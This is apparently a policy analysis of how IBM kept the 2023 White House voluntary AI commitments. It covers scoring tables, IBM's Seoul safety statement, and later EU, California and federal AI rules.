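The total reached 1.5 million by the end of 2025, according to IBM's *Data and Policies*. IBM therefore needed another 0.5 million in 2026, half as many as it had added the year before. IBM's *Impact in practice* still gives the end of 2026 as the deadline. The target looks within reach, but IBM had not published a figure for 2026 by early December, so it is too early to say that IBM has met it.

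The count is also hard to check. IBM doesn't define "trained" in its table, so a reader can't tell whether a short online lesson is enough, and the table doesn't show how many learners came from underrepresented communities. An outside firm reviewed the greenhouse gas figures on the same page, but IBM mentions no such review of the learner numbers. The exact total matters less for commitment 8, because companies promised only to support education and training and set no numerical target.

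IBM has continued to fund related projects. In November 2026 it announced four recipients of free technology and expertise, including a project to help US teacher-training programmes prepare for AI (IBM, 2026). Another recipient, the nonprofit Ramona Technologies, helps job seekers in Latin America spot fraud and bias in job adverts, and will use Granite to analyse adverts in Spanish. These projects support education and work, which the commitment covers, but they probably wouldn't earn the point for public understanding because they serve particular groups rather than explaining AI to citizens in general.

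### IBM's total score

IBM earned 16 of 30 points, or 53.3%. This matched the average for all 16 signatories and was the best result among the eight companies that signed in September 2023, which averaged 44.6%. IBM came seventh overall, behind six companies that all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members share information about risks.

The table compares IBM with the average on each commitment.

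| Commitment | IBM's points | IBM | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |
| 2. Sharing information | 2 of 4 | 50% | 53% |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| 4. Rewarding reports of flaws | 0 of 2 | 0% | 34% |
| 5. Labelling sound and images | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| 6. Reporting on models | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
| 7. Research on social risks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
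| 8. Public benefit | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| All indicators | 16 of 30 | 53% | 53% |

IBM's total depends heavily on how many indicators the study assigns to each commitment. Public reporting, where IBM did well, has seven indicators, while the three commitments on which it scored zero have eight in total. If each commitment counts equally, IBM's score falls to 44%, below the average of 49%. IBM also no longer has a clear lead over the rest of the September group, because Palantir's and Salesforce's scores also round to 44%.

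The four default points for labelling also raise IBM's score. Without them, IBM has 12 of 26, or 46%. Comparing that with other companies' full scores would be unfair, since many of them also received default points. With commitment 5 removed for every company, the average is about 47%, which puts IBM just below average but still first in the September group.

These comparisons use the study's detailed tables. The study's text gives Palantir a lower total, 36.7% instead of 47%, but the published average for the September group matches the tables. IBM's score is the same in the text and the tables.

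## What IBM reported afterwards, and what became of the pledge

IBM does not appear to have published an account of how it kept the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that released material about their conduct under the pledge or otherwise discussed it: the seven July signatories and Salesforce, which signed alongside IBM. IBM had no duty to report on anything except new models, and it got less prompting than the July group. On the pledge's first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven July companies what they had done, and six answered.

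### Salesforce's progress report

Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) came out about a year after the signing. It summarises a longer white paper and goes through the commitments in order. Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, and said this work had led to improvements such as a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe output from one marketing feature. It also reported spending more than $18.9 million on bug bounties.

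Some of its answers don't fit the commitments they are meant to address. Under the commitment on watermarks and provenance data, the summary describes more than 350 ethics reviews of AI products but mentions no watermark. Under public reporting, it cites model cards for predictive models, but the model-specific commitments cover generative ones. Wang and colleagues also rejected the bug bounty claim because Salesforce hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems. They gave Salesforce no points for red-teaming despite the 21 exercises. Its total score was 15 out of 30, one point below IBM's.

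So a progress report did little for Salesforce's score, and a company that overstates its progress can leave readers worse informed than one that reports nothing. But Wang and colleagues could dispute the bug bounty claim only because Salesforce had made it. IBM's nearest equivalent is Krishna's remark in October 2023 that the commitments matched IBM's existing practices, which is too general to check against any single promise.

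### IBM's own reports

IBM's *2023 ESG Report*, its yearly review of environmental, social and governance work, does not include the White House commitments in its list of the year's highlights in AI policy. The list does include Montgomery's Senate testimony, IBM's welcome for Biden's executive order and its signing of Canada's voluntary code on generative AI. The commitments are also missing from the report's list of collaborations on responsible technology, which includes a call for research proposals and a professional certification scheme. It is odd that the report mentions the Canadian code but omits the American pledge from both lists, though this doesn't mean that IBM had stopped following the pledge.

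A year later, in a report on the first five years of its AI Ethics Board, IBM (2024) described an internal "AI Baseline", a set of principles that recur across regulations and voluntary commitments. IBM uses the Baseline in its company-wide programme for managing data, privacy and AI. This is sensible for a business that operates in more than 175 countries, since many pledges contain the same requirements and separate procedures for each would waste effort. However, IBM did not publish the Baseline or name the commitments behind it, so readers can't tell whether the White House pledge was one of them.

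Anthropic has addressed the same overlap with a public web page that lists every commitment it has made, the actions it has taken on each, and where one action serves several pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as a model for other companies, but note that it doesn't prove Anthropic has met any particular standard. IBM could probably produce something similar from the Baseline with little effort.

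According to the 2024 report, each IBM business unit also has staff called AI Ethics Focal Points, who check what data an AI project uses, who will use the result and where, and whether it could cause harm if used for another purpose. They set safeguards and pass harder cases to the board, which a committee of senior executives oversees. Commitment 7 calls for an empowered internal team, and this structure is better evidence of one than the governance product IBM sells. IBM doesn't disclose how many projects the board has changed or refused, so the board's influence is hard to judge.

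In a later article about the same anniversary, IBM gave three examples of voluntary AI commitments: the European Commission's AI Pact, the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The examples again did not include the White House pledge.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, IBM and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Montgomery said IBM was "proud to continue our international engagement", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

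*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) opens by restating all eight White House promises in shortened form. IBM therefore affirmed them again, to two other governments, and this version has no expiry clause. But it covers only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Granite has never been in that class, so the Seoul version has the same limitation for IBM as the July text.

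The new part of the Seoul commitments concerns severe risks. Each company sets thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, with examples of situations that would cross them. It then assesses how close its models are to the thresholds, explains which safeguards will keep them below, and describes what it will do if a model crosses one. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework covering these steps before the next AI summit, in France.

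IBM published its answer on 7 February 2025, three days before that summit opened. The table sets it against the main requirements.

| What Seoul asks for | What IBM's statement offers |
|---|---|
| Assessment of risks before and after release | A four-step process, described in general terms |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples | None |
| Safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | Guardrail models and other tools, not tied to any threshold |
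| A procedure if a model crosses a threshold | None |
| A promise to hold back a model that can't be made safe | None |
| An explanation of how outsiders help assess risk | Partnerships and open-source work, but no outside assessment of severe risks |

Much of the statement lists earlier work, some of it done years before the pledge. For example, IBM co-founded the Partnership on AI in 2016.

Later in 2025, IBM disclosed that it requires a minimum AttaQ score for release. It could have built a framework around that requirement, but it would have had to add tests for the severe risks that most companies' frameworks address, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking.

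METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did not count the statement as a safety framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what companies have published, describes IBM as having summarised its existing governance practices. This puts IBM above six companies that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Inflection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks, out of the 20 that had joined the Seoul commitments by December 2025.

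METR's standard for inclusion was not especially strict. The twelve include Cohere, another September signatory that sells mainly to businesses. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for halting development or deployment. The framework deals largely with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code, risks that IBM's customers would also recognise. Nvidia's framework also lacks capability thresholds but includes conditions for halting development.

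The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the Seoul signatories in February 2025. It found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The report singled out Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. IBM's answer also falls short on this test, because a statement without thresholds could not fully satisfy the text.

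IBM's best defence would be that none of its models counted as frontier AI, though it didn't make this argument in its statement. Even if none did, IBM could have published a short framework that set thresholds, reported tests showing that Granite was well below them and stated when it would test again. METR offers a sample framework for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee safety either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but finds they have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

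### IBM's case for openness and rules based on use

IBM wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI, as Montgomery urged the Senate to do, to hold both the makers and the users of AI accountable, and to avoid a licensing system for developers. The same model can summarise contracts or help decide who gets a loan, and the second use needs much closer control. IBM applies the same reasoning in its internal reviews, which examine a project's users and purpose.

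This works well where IBM knows the customer, but less well for Granite models that anyone can download, because IBM can't review projects it doesn't know about. Some dangers also depend more on what a model can do than on what its developer intended. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would be dangerous even if IBM had released it for office work. Seoul's thresholds address that kind of danger, whereas rules based on use would mostly apply too late.

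IBM also argues that open models are safer because more people examine them and find flaws that developers can then fix. The Ethics Board report puts this as "Open is safe". Outsiders can test Granite more thoroughly than a model they can reach only through a company's website, and they don't need IBM's permission. But IBM can fix only later versions, not the copies people already have, so decisions made before release matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

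The practical risk is probably small at present. If stronger open-weight models are already available, someone with bad intentions gains little from Granite. A framework would matter more if IBM released a much more capable model, and the limits would be easier to agree on before that model existed.

### The pledge under the Trump administration

After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked signatories whether they would keep the commitments under the new president. IBM did not answer directly. It affirmed its support for transparency and opposed mandatory third-party audits, which the September 2023 text doesn't require. IBM has since voluntarily paid for an outside audit by Schellman, which certified IBM's management of Granite.

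Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The pledge had been meant as a bridge to federal action, and the order was the main such action. The commitments stayed in place, and IBM doesn't appear to have withdrawn from them. But the White House staff who had negotiated them were gone, and the new administration had little reason to ask companies about its predecessor's arrangement.

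### Whether later laws have ended the pledge

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Two sets of rules now cover many of those issues, but their most relevant parts apply only to developers of very large models.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and an accompanying code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. METR quotes both the code and the California law as guidance on what a framework should contain. These rules legally require the companies they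 cover to do much of what the Seoul commitments asked for.

Whether the two sets of rules apply to IBM depends mainly on how much computation it uses to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. IBM trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.0 on about 12 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion, or roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. That model is older than both sets of rules, but it gives an idea of scale.

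| Rules | Training computation | Granite 3.0 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ | Large enough | Copyright policy and public summary of training data |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ | About 17 times too small | Risk assessment, security and incident reports |
| California, frontier models | Above 10²⁶ | About 170 times too small | Safety framework for large developers |

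A newer Granite model of similar size would therefore fall under the basic European duties. IBM has signed the code of practice, but its safety chapter applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. The EU can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough, though this seems unlikely for Granite.

The basic duties have little in common with the White House pledge, which doesn't mention copyright or commit companies to describing their training data. The EU also requires technical documentation, which is closer to commitment 6, but it exempts many openly licensed models. The rules that resemble commitments 1 and 3, on testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, apply only to models much larger than Granite 3.0.

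Labelling is a partial exception. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to label AI-made images, video and sound, and the EU's labelling rules also cover text. Both overlap with commitment 5, though that commitment required little of IBM.

On the most natural reading, then, the pledge has not expired for IBM. A company could argue that the clause requires only that such regulations exist, even if they don't apply to its own models, but then IBM would strangely lose its voluntary duties without gaining legal ones. The first reading also has an odd result. Because the new laws cover the most powerful models, the pledge would end first for companies such as OpenAI and last longest for companies like IBM, whose models pose less risk.

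### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A legal analysis on Mondaq calls it a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything that might slow AI development. The order responded to the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software within two months.

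The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a new voluntary arrangement. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

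The scheme is much narrower than the 2023 pledge, since it covers cybersecurity but not bias, privacy, watermarks or public reports. It is stronger in one respect, because government experts can examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. It doesn't trigger the expiry clause, because the order rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and a voluntary scheme is hard to describe as a regulation.

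IBM welcomed the order the same day. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) stressed the security of open-source software and said IBM looked forward to supporting the federal effort. He did not offer Granite for government testing or mention the 2023 commitments. An older Commerce Department programme already gave the government access to companies' models. Insurance Journal listed Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as its participants, but not IBM.

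IBM may have more to contribute to another part of the order, a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate repairs. IBM owns Red Hat, a major supplier of open-source software, so it has expertise and a commercial interest in that work.
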